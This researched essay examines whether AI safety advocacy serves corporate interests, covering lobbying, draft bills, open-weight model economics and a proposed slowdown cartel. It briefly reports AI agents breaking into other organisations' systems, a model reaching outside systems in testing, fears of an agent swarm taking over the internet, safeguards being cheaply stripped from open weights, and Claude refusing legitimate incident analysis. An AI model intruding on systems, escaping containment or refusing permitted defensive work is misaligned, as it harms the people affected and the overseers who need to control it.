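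Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks that paid them to rate mortgage securities could take their business elsewhere if they disliked the rating. A developer that pays for its own audit can still get an honest one, but someone has to be able to bar careless auditors.

Both bills would override the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois but leave child-safety laws in place. Anthropic's draft would also have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is under existing law. He also objected that judges would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available.

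The draft also did not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so with state laws overridden, only Congress could have tightened the rules. But Hashim considers its provisions on companies' security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research better than FRONTIER's.

### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic's account of the draft changed over the following weeks. At first, the company said the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", the plan it had published with Amodei's essay, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026).

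Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, then gave a longer defence, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that a few congressional offices had wanted to see the company's ideas as legislation. He said the draft left out some things Anthropic would like to become law, including ideas that were too new, such as those in Amodei's essay on slowing down AI development. He defended the role of the courts because a power to halt models could be abused, but agreed that the standard of proof shouldn't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He promised to rewrite the language on state laws so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

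Cimino also said the harm thresholds came directly from California law, but this only partly justifies them. That law, SB 53, uses the numbers to define the risks that a developer must plan for and report on. Anthropic's draft used them to decide when the government could step in, and also required the danger to be imminent. Thresholds that are suitable for planning can be far too high for deciding when a government may use emergency powers.

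Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy, rejected the defence. He thinks the government should be able to take down a dangerous model before arguing the case in court, because some mistakes with AI can't be undone. He takes the risk of abuse seriously, but notes that the government already improvises such powers, as it did in June with Anthropic's Fable 5, and he argues that a formal power with a quick appeal would be better for everyone.

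On 7 December, Amodei said he had not read the draft. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, he said his team had gone beyond its task by turning concepts into a complete document, and that the draft's language on pre-emption was too broad. He added that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed and that he would personally lobby for AI laws in the coming months.

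Outsiders can't check whether Amodei had read the draft, and his statement is hard to reconcile with the company's first one. Whether he had read it matters less than it might seem, because congressional offices had Anthropic's text while a stronger bill was pending, regardless of who at the company had approved it.

The draft is consistent with a wish to avoid oversight, since Anthropic had praised strict testing in June and then circulated a text weaker than both its own proposal and the FRONTIER Act. It is poor evidence of a plan to keep rivals out, because cheap audits and a high bar for blocking models would have helped newcomers too. Hashim offers a more specific explanation, that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted Anthropic and the company was now trying to protect itself. That motive is still self-interested, but a company can fear how this government would use a power and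 also believe that its own technology is dangerous.

### Lobbying and campaign money

The companies that talk least about extinction have long spent more on lobbying than the others. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million, though Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI.

In the 2026 midterm elections, most of the AI industry's money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Two rival networks dominated. The table draws on Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

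| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent donors | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna | Dario Amodei ($1 million); Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit |
| Spending on Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

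Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Sledge calculates that the two networks spent $50.7 million on all the primaries, including $21.3 million, or 42 percent, on Bores. (The figures in the table come from a slightly different count.) Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and did not share the group's views.

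Anthropic barred anyone from spending its donation on elections. This limits election spending less than it seems to, because a group that gets millions for its other work can ask the rest of its donors to pay for campaigns.

Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis, reports that the super PAC had spent only $7.4 million by late October and held $34 million in cash. It had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which a watchdog says broke disclosure rules. Its largest spending on a close race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

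Stan puts AI super PACs' total spending at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress, not counting state elections. Transformer reported that Google and Meta had funded a $10 million super PAC for candidates to the California legislature, and the New York Times reported that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races around the country.

In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races did lose. But Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats, where money is less likely to change the result than to earn the goodwill of a legislator who will soon vote on AI bills. Those votes will be better evidence of what the donors got for their money than the election results.

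Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors ahead of the midterms. The center, which campaigns for tighter rules on political money, objects that a few donors drown out everyone else, including people worried about jobs, privacy or the environment. This objection is strong whichever donor network wins. But the total combines donations to rival networks that were trying to defeat each other, so it isn't evidence of what "the industry" wants.

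The largest network wanted to limit regulation, and fear of extinction was of little use to it. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its purpose as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who push for them. Andreessen has mocked warnings about extinction for years. Brockman is a better example for critics, because he helps run a company whose chief executive signed the extinction statement, yet he personally funds a campaign against the state laws that address catastrophic risk. OpenAI can say that the donation was personal, but it is what critics would expect from a company that praises regulation in general but resists specific rules.

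### What interviews and meeting records show

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for a 2024 paper about regulatory capture. Fifteen named agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials take up, as a main way companies shape policy. Thirteen named direct advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control over information. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. They were less concerned about strict rules that shut out small companies.

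The 17 experts' answers support critics who say that companies choose which dangers governments discuss. However, 17 opinions can't establish how often this happens, and experts who read a lot about regulatory capture may overestimate how common it is.

Records of meetings are more objective, though they show access rather than influence. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. It found that 84 of the 97 were with companies or trade associations, 12 were with civil society groups, and one was with academics. The records don't include what anyone asked for. The paper OpenAI sent to Brussels in 2022 became public only because a journalist requested it, and Anthropic's draft only because somebody leaked it. In both, the company asked for lighter rules than its chief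 executive had called for, or would soon call for, in public.

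## Who gains from limits on open-weight models?

Since 2023, critics have accused developers of closed models of spreading fear of extinction to get limits on open-weight models. The accusation is plausible because a model that anyone can download competes directly with what companies like OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

### How a free model limits prices

Only the owner of a closed AI model and its chosen partners can sell access to it, so the owner sets the price. Once a developer has published a model's weights, any company with enough chips can usually host it, and competition between hosts pushes the price towards the cost of running the model.

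Suppose hosting an open-weight model costs $2 per million tokens and a closed rival charges $10. A customer that uses 500 million tokens a month would pay $1,000 for the open-weight model or $5,000 for the closed one. The closed developer has to justify the difference with better quality or service.

It may be able to. Stout cites the technology analyst Ben Thompson's point that customers care about the cost of a finished task. If a task takes 10,000 tokens on the closed model, the tokens might cost 10 cents. The open-weight model might need more attempts and use 30,000 tokens, costing 6 cents. If it also makes mistakes in five more tasks out of every hundred, and each mistake wastes $2 of an employee's time, that adds an average of 10 cents per task. The total is then 16 cents per task for the open-weight model, compared with 10 cents for the closed one.

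In this example, the closed developer could charge up to $16 per million tokens before switching would save the customer money. If the open-weight model improved until it needed no extra attempts and made no extra mistakes, that ceiling would fall to $2. An open-weight model that nearly matches the closed one therefore threatens closed developers much more than a mediocre one at the same price.

Customers who never switch to open-weight models can also benefit from them, because they can threaten to switch. The small share of business spending that goes to open-weight models may therefore understate their effect on prices. Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to roughly 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. That figure probably overstates the effect, since people use OpenRouter to shop around.

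The pressure on prices lasts only while somebody keeps paying to train new open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, wrote that leading Chinese developers run at a heavy loss with state support. It also wrote that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Stout doubts that a company that gives models away can later raise prices enough to recover its losses. He is right about the models it has already released, but those soon go out of date, and the company can charge for the next one.

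### The accusations of 2023

In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded the AI research group Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, and so were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He said lobbyists were using that fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open-source developers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture.

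On 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit opened, Mozilla published a joint statement on AI safety and openness, which Ng and LeCun signed. The signatories accepted that people could abuse open models but argued that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called the idea that only tight proprietary control could protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

LeCun's employer had released the weights of its Llama 2 model that summer, so he was defending its strategy. Geoffrey Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, which is hard to explain if the warnings were a big-company plot. But Altman had asked Congress five months earlier to require licences for AI models, although he wanted less capable open-source models exempted.

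The limits that Ng and LeCun feared were not imposed. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule that covered the weights of the most capable closed models but exempted published weights. *The open weight paradox* quotes the Commerce Department's judgement that the benefits of publishing weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, and in July its AI Action Plan encouraged developers to release open-weight models.

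### Kimi K3 and distillation

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a much lower price than comparable models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules* puts its price roughly 40 percent below that of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Moonshot said K3 still trailed the most powerful proprietary models. British and American government testers found K3 significantly worse at hacking than other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

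Four days after the release, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that officials might ban the most advanced Chinese models, a move that "could lock in dominance by OpenAI and Anthropic". Then on 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions.

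To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is much cheaper than developing the same capabilities from scratch. The practice is common, and a company may legitimately distil its own models, or another owner's with permission. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models. Stout notes that Anthropic had already accused three Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

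It is uncertain how much of K3's quality came from distillation. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who didn't think K3's performance "can be explained away by distillation". His doubt deserves some weight because OpenAI would gain if people believed that it could. The House committee nevertheless concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rested on abilities taken from American models. In either case, the accusation concerned false accounts and smuggled chips, which a company could also use to build a closed model.

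Uren also cites an unnamed source close to the administration, who told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Records of this lobbying would be strong evidence of regulatory capture, but so far the only evidence is one anonymous remark that names no company.

### Who signed the letter

On 24 July, technology companies and investors published an open letter asking the American government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and not to confuse distillation with theft. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories. By 3 August, the copy Microsoft published had more than 270. The table lists the best-known signatories and their business interests.

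| Company | Signed | Business interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 24 July | Sells chips to anyone who runs a model |
| Microsoft | 24 July | Rents out computing power and hosts many developers' models, but also owns a large stake in OpenAI |
| Meta | 24 July | Publishes the weights of some models and sells access to a closed one |
| Mistral, Reflection, Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs | 24 July | Publish weights, so limits could hit their own products |
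| Hugging Face | 24 July | Distributes open-weight models |
| Dell, IBM | 24 July | Sell equipment and services to businesses that run models themselves |
| Replit, Perplexity | 24 July | Build products on other developers' models and gain when those get cheaper |
| Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | 24 July | Invest in start-ups that need cheap models |
| Google, OpenAI | 25–26 July | Sell closed models that open-weight ones undercut, but also release some open-weight models |
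| Amazon, SpaceX | By 3 August | Rent out computing power; Amazon also owns a stake in Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Did not sign | Sells closed models |

Nvidia's interest is the clearest. When models get cheaper, people use them more and need more chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) adds that open-weight models often run in company data centres and smaller clouds, whose owners, unlike Google and Amazon, don't design chips they could use instead of Nvidia's. Nvidia has also invested about $800 million in Reflection and agreed in September to buy Hugging Face, both of which were among the letter's first signatories. It keeps its own CUDA toolkit proprietary.

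OpenAI's signature on the letter is harder to explain if closed developers want open-weight models banned. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suggests that OpenAI feared letting the government decide which models companies may offer. OpenAI had just been required to work closely with officials before it could release GPT-5.6 Sol. But signing required no sacrifice from OpenAI, and it signed only after the letter had attracted a lot of attention. Around the same time, Ball argued that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models.

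David Sacks and others took Anthropic's absence from the signatories as evidence that it was using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. That absence is weak evidence by itself, since Apple and Oracle did not sign either.

### What Anthropic asked for instead

In a reply published on Anthropic's website on 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about hackers or terrorists, because they are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses. He conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this "has never been my goal".

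Amodei asked for three other measures: stricter controls on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The real AI doomsday scenario* claims that he would effectively send open-source models to "software jail", which exaggerates his proposal. But his measures could still burden open-weight developers more than closed ones, each in a different way.

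Chip controls on China apply whether or not a developer publishes its weights. But most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so if the controls work, fewer good free models will appear and closed American developers can charge more. American open-weight developers such as Reflection would also gain. So would every American company short of chips, including Anthropic, because Nvidia would have fewer foreign customers to supply. Nvidia would lose sales, which gives its chief executive a reason to oppose the controls.

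People disagree about whether the controls work. Stout calls them expensive speed bumps that pushed Chinese companies to develop their own technology. Amodei argues that China can't make enough chips to build more powerful models than the United States, but that distillation and smuggling let it partly get around this limit.

Action against distillation (training one model on another's outputs) burdens developers who are behind, including most open-weight developers, because nobody needs to copy a weaker model. The burden depends largely on how broadly the law defines the offence. A law against false accounts and disguised traffic would not affect an honest start-up, but one that gave companies ownership of everything their models write could stop a small developer from training on text that happens to include some of it.

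Anthropic has already acted without a new law. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes the defences the company announced in October, which include a system that detects bulk copying and wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 percent of cases. If that rate applies to accounts, the system could still wrongly flag up to 1,000 of every million honest customers. Anthropic said its defences had cut the amount of extractable reasoning by 90 to 99 percent.

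Mandatory testing could disadvantage open models more than any other limit, though it sounds the most neutral. Suppose two identical models can both explain how to make a dangerous pathogen. The owner of the closed one adds a filter that blocks such questions, watches for people trying to get around it, and passes the test. The other developer wants to publish its model's weights. Anyone could then run that model without a filter, so a competent examiner would test it that way, and it would fail under the same rule that allowed the closed model to be sold.

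This difference comes from how the technology works, and an honest regulator would arrive at it without any lobbying. It would still benefit closed developers, who could keep selling the most capable models while open-weight developers would have to stop at the level of ability that is safe in anyone's hands. Amodei's claim that his proposals help challengers is therefore less convincing for challengers that publish their weights, though he would exempt less capable models entirely. A regulator could soften the effect by considering how much danger a new model adds beyond that of models people can already download.

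The timing doesn't show what motivated Amodei. He was already calling for tighter chip controls in January 2025, long before K3, but that was just after DeepSeek, another Chinese company, had alarmed investors with a cheap open-weight model.

### Why released weights are riskier

A company that discovers a dangerous flaw in a closed model can change the model that day or switch it off, but nobody can recall open weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The company can also monitor how customers use its model and close suspicious accounts. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this because it doesn't know who is running the model.

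The safeguards are also easy to remove. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting its parameters, and anyone who has the parameters can adjust them again. The House committee put the cost of stripping safeguards from one advanced Chinese model at a few thousand dollars. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, says it sometimes takes minutes. He reports that Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, asked a modified Chinese model how to make poliovirus, adding that he wanted to start a pandemic, and the model answered. The answer may not have been a working recipe, but a closed service could have refused the request and flagged the account.

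Open-weight models also gain dangerous abilities soon after closed ones do. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. By September, according to the House committee, an American frontier developer was reporting that the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee does not name the developer, and an American developer has an interest in alarming people about Chinese rivals. But the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far.

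Misuse of open-weight models may already have victims. In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports that the House committee cites, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China powered by a DeepSeek model.

The risk could be worse in biology than in software. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within hours, and the same model that found the flaw may help to fix it. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while vaccinating a population would take years. If he is right, attackers would have an advantage even if everyone had the same model. In its strongest form, this argument holds even if very few users are dangerous. If ten million people use a model and one in a million wants to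 cause mass death, that is ten people, and a developer that has published the model's weights cannot monitor how any of them use it.

### The case for openness

The best example of open-weight models helping defenders is Hugging Face's investigation after OpenAI agents broke into its systems in July. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), Hugging Face first used Anthropic's Claude models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards didn't distinguish between analysing an attack and launching one. It then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu. Uren adds that this let Hugging Face analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending sensitive data to another company.

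Closed developers could fix this problem by giving trusted investigators a version with fewer restrictions, and Anthropic and OpenAI already run programmes that give selected security experts access to special models. But a small company under attack may not be in such a programme, and it would depend on a supplier's permission to defend itself.

Defenders of openness also argue that outsiders can examine a published model for flaws, as programmers do with open-source software. This is partly true, because access to the weights lets researchers run experiments that no closed developer would allow. But nobody can read trillions of numbers as they would read code, and when someone finds a flaw, nobody can make every user install the repair. *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, from the European think tank CFG, draws the same contrast with ordinary software.

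The argument about independence is stronger. If a few closed developers supply everyone, one technical failure or government order can cut off thousands of businesses, as the temporary restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 suggested. A business that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the developer or a government later decides, though this permanence also makes a dangerous model hard to contain. CFG warns that Europeans who rely on Chinese models are merely swapping one dependency for another. They would depend on China for new versions, but nobody could take away the models they already had.

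Opponents of limits add that bans stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy answers that most people download weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on the big clouds, and American law can reach both. His case is stronger for the largest models, which are too big for home computers. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, K3 would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory, dozens of times what a good home computer has. Criminals could still rent computers abroad or use a smaller model, so he wants China to help enforce limits.

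Neither side's argument justifies treating all open-weight models alike. A model that summarises hotel bookings poses little risk, so limits on it would mostly protect closed developers from competition. If a model gives real help with a pandemic weapon, limiting it is worth making everyone else pay more for tokens. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiered release as a middle way, in which the developer gives more people access in stages instead of publishing everything at once.

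### What the United States did

By December 2026 the United States had not banned open-weight models. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that let the government examine some new models up to 30 days before release. Companies learned the details on 4 August. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the tests were officially voluntary and covered only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Open-weight models were exempt at first, though officials might review them later if their abilities improved sharply. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework explicitly leaves open models alone once developers have released them. The White House had still not published the framework in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called it a de facto licensing system.

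The government's main response to dangerous AI pressured OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and spared the developers who compete with them on price, which is nearly the opposite of what the smokescreen claim predicts. MacCarthy attributes the exemption for open-weight models partly to a successful campaign by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. He thinks bans are a terrible idea but finds the exemption senseless. For example, a closed Meta model reached outside systems during testing, and Meta planned to publish the weights of a newer version, which would exempt it from the review.

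Officials had seriously considered harsher measures against Chinese developers, including sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which cites the New York Times. After protests from Silicon Valley, the administration focused on making American models more competitive. The law was another obstacle. Stout points out that the Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports to a company but doesn't stop Americans from downloading its files, and that a law on emergency economic powers exempts informational materials.

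Congress was mainly interested in keeping Chinese models out of government. A bill introduced on 1 October would stop federal agencies from buying these models or software built on them. The Senate's proposed defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models from ten Chinese companies or models substantially derived from them. Neither was law in mid-October. If they pass, American developers of both open and closed models will gain government customers, and a small software company that built its product on Kimi, a Chinese model, will have to rebuild it or give up government sales.

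The administration did partly meet Amodei's request on chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports a November rule that restricts sales to outside data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. Beijing may also limit the supply of open-weight models. In October it announced draft export controls, which CNAS, an American think tank, described as a possible shift away from Beijing's support for openness. American customers could then lose cheap Chinese models even if Washington never bans them.

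The House committee's November report examined the use of these models at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and found that the United States had no open-weight alternative as good at the same price. Its first group of recommendations is about building one. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

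## Is an agreed slowdown a safety measure or a cartel?

Safety tests and limits on open-weight models could help the leading AI developers indirectly, by burdening their rivals. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that the leading developers agree to improve their models more slowly, which could help them directly. Many people who fear extinction have wanted a slowdown since the pause letter of 2023. But competitors who agree to compete less are forming a cartel, which is usually illegal.

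### The proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, which had sped up progress drastically since about the summer. The second was his fear that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked other organisations' systems in July could take over the internet.

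He did not propose to stop training models. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team from an outside group, such as the evaluator METR, the kind of access that an employee has. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
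2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei warned that some of this would be "legally challenging" and need government support.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, and work out how to verify it.

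In 2023, Amodei saw little point in a pause because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compared studying the safety of those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026, he argued that an extra year or two would let researchers learn from models that do misbehave. He added that a coordinated slowdown would give developers this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", wording that would concern competition lawyers.

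His main rivals, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, all said they agreed on 12 September, the day the essay came out, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy".

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a controlled pace for the most advanced models. He still thought stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. He named China as the partner for the third step but insisted that the United States keep its export controls.

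His description of the second step had also changed. In September, companies were to coordinate with government support, but in November, governments and industry were to "work together to govern the pace of AI". The change matters because companies are much safer legally when they obey a law than when they make a private deal. The political timing had also improved. Stanton (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January.

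### Why competition lawyers are suspicious

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Price-fixing is the best-known example, but companies can hurt their customers just as much by agreeing to produce less or to improve their products more slowly. A customer who pays the same $20 a month for a worse model than competition would have produced is in effect paying a higher price.

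Antitrust authorities have twice accused car makers of agreeing not to compete on pollution controls. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American manufacturers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled without admitting wrongdoing. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

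AI companies could save money through an agreed slowdown whether or not it made anyone safer. Suppose four of them each spend $20 billion a year only to keep pace with one another. If all four agree to halve that spending, none of them falls behind, so their market shares stay the same and each saves $10 billion a year.

Something similar happened with cigarettes. In 1969 the American tobacco companies offered to stop advertising on television and radio, and asked for an antitrust exemption so that they could stop together. Congress instead banned the advertisements, starting in January 1971. The companies' advertising costs fell sharply in the first year, and none lost customers to a rival that still advertised on air. The ban was also supposed to protect public health, but it ended most of the free anti-smoking messages that broadcasters had been running in reply to the advertisements.

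The AI example can also show why a company might refuse to slow down alone. Suppose each company earns $30 billion a year before paying for research. A company that halves its research spending alone loses $5 billion in earnings to each of the other three, and a company that maintains its spending while the others cut back takes $5 billion from each. The table gives one company's annual profit after research spending.

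| | It spends $20 billion | It spends $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The other three spend $20 billion each | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| The other three spend $10 billion each | $25 billion | $20 billion |

Each of the four companies makes $5 billion more by spending the full amount, whatever the others do. So they all keep racing and make $10 billion each, although they would make $20 billion each if they all slowed down.

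Defenders of the proposal can point to the top row, where a company that slows down alone loses half its profit and the race continues without it. Critics can point to the bottom right corner, where an agreement has doubled everyone's profit. Both are right about the incentives, so we can't tell why companies want an agreement just from knowing that they would benefit from it.

The agreement would be fragile, because each member could make another $5 billion by secretly speeding up. George Stigler argued in 1964 that a cartel has to be able to catch members who cheat. Embedded evaluators could catch them, but a safety agreement would need evaluators for the same reason, so their presence doesn't show whether the agreement is a safety measure or a cartel.

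The table leaves out the danger to everyone else. If racing adds a tenth of a percentage point a year to the chance of a disaster that costs $100 trillion, the expected cost is $100 billion a year, and most of it falls on people who are neither shareholders nor customers. Nobody knows the real probability, but faster progress in AI may put the public at risk. This is the main difference from the car cases, in which faster progress on exhaust systems would have made the public safer.

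### The request for an exemption

Amodei expected legal trouble, and wrote in the September essay that it would help if the American government mediated between the companies, or at least issued "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework but did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a bigger request, in which AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption" that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Such an exemption might let the chief executives of rival companies agree on how good next year's models should be, whereas a narrow waiver might let their engineers discuss how a model evaded its monitors.

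Congress had considered the idea before Amodei's essay. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies during the year's negotiations over the defence bill.

Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), was the first official to react publicly to Amodei's pitch. He stressed that he was giving a personal opinion, and he did not name Anthropic. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports him saying that companies asking for regulation wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", and that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" if they wanted an antitrust exemption as well. With the phrase "moat-digging", the administration also accuses the companies of wanting to keep competitors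 out.

Ferguson offered no evidence about anyone's motives, but he was right to look at the two requests together. A slowdown is profitable only if customers can't go elsewhere. If closed developers slowed to half speed and open-weight developers did not, open-weight models would close their four-month gap in about eight months, or somewhat longer if their developers had been distilling the closed models. The companies in the agreement would then start to lose customers, unless something held open-weight developers back. Chip controls, action against distillation, and safety tests that open-weight models struggle to pass could all do that, and Amodei has asked for all three.

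Each of those measures has a safety argument. A slowdown that bound only the most careful developers would not make anyone much safer, so someone sincerely concerned about safety would want it to bind all of them. But a cartel needs almost exactly the same thing, which is a good reason for the government not to let the companies set the terms.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they argue that the companies broke section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve competing products more slowly. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, and are seeking an order against the agreement and treble damages (three times the customers' loss). If a slowdown made each subscription worth $2 less a month, the loss per subscriber would be $24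 a year and the award $72. For ten million subscribers the award would be $720 million, so a company would have good reason to want an exemption first.

Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on what executives said in public, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. For confirmation they cite Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who said three days after the essay that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. They also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows he knew the plan was legally risky, and that the companies' decision to go ahead without one shows intent.

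The argument is ingenious, but the evidence is thin. A court may find that executives who praised an idea had not yet agreed to do anything specific. The plaintiffs also sued six days after the essay, before any subscriber could have noticed slower progress. Lehane's remark is their best evidence, though the companies may have spent those weeks on something lawful, such as a shared method for testing models.

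The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they don't object to companies asking Congress for regulation or even an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. He evidently sees no conflict between fearing extinction and suing over a slowdown. No ruling had been publicly reported by early December.

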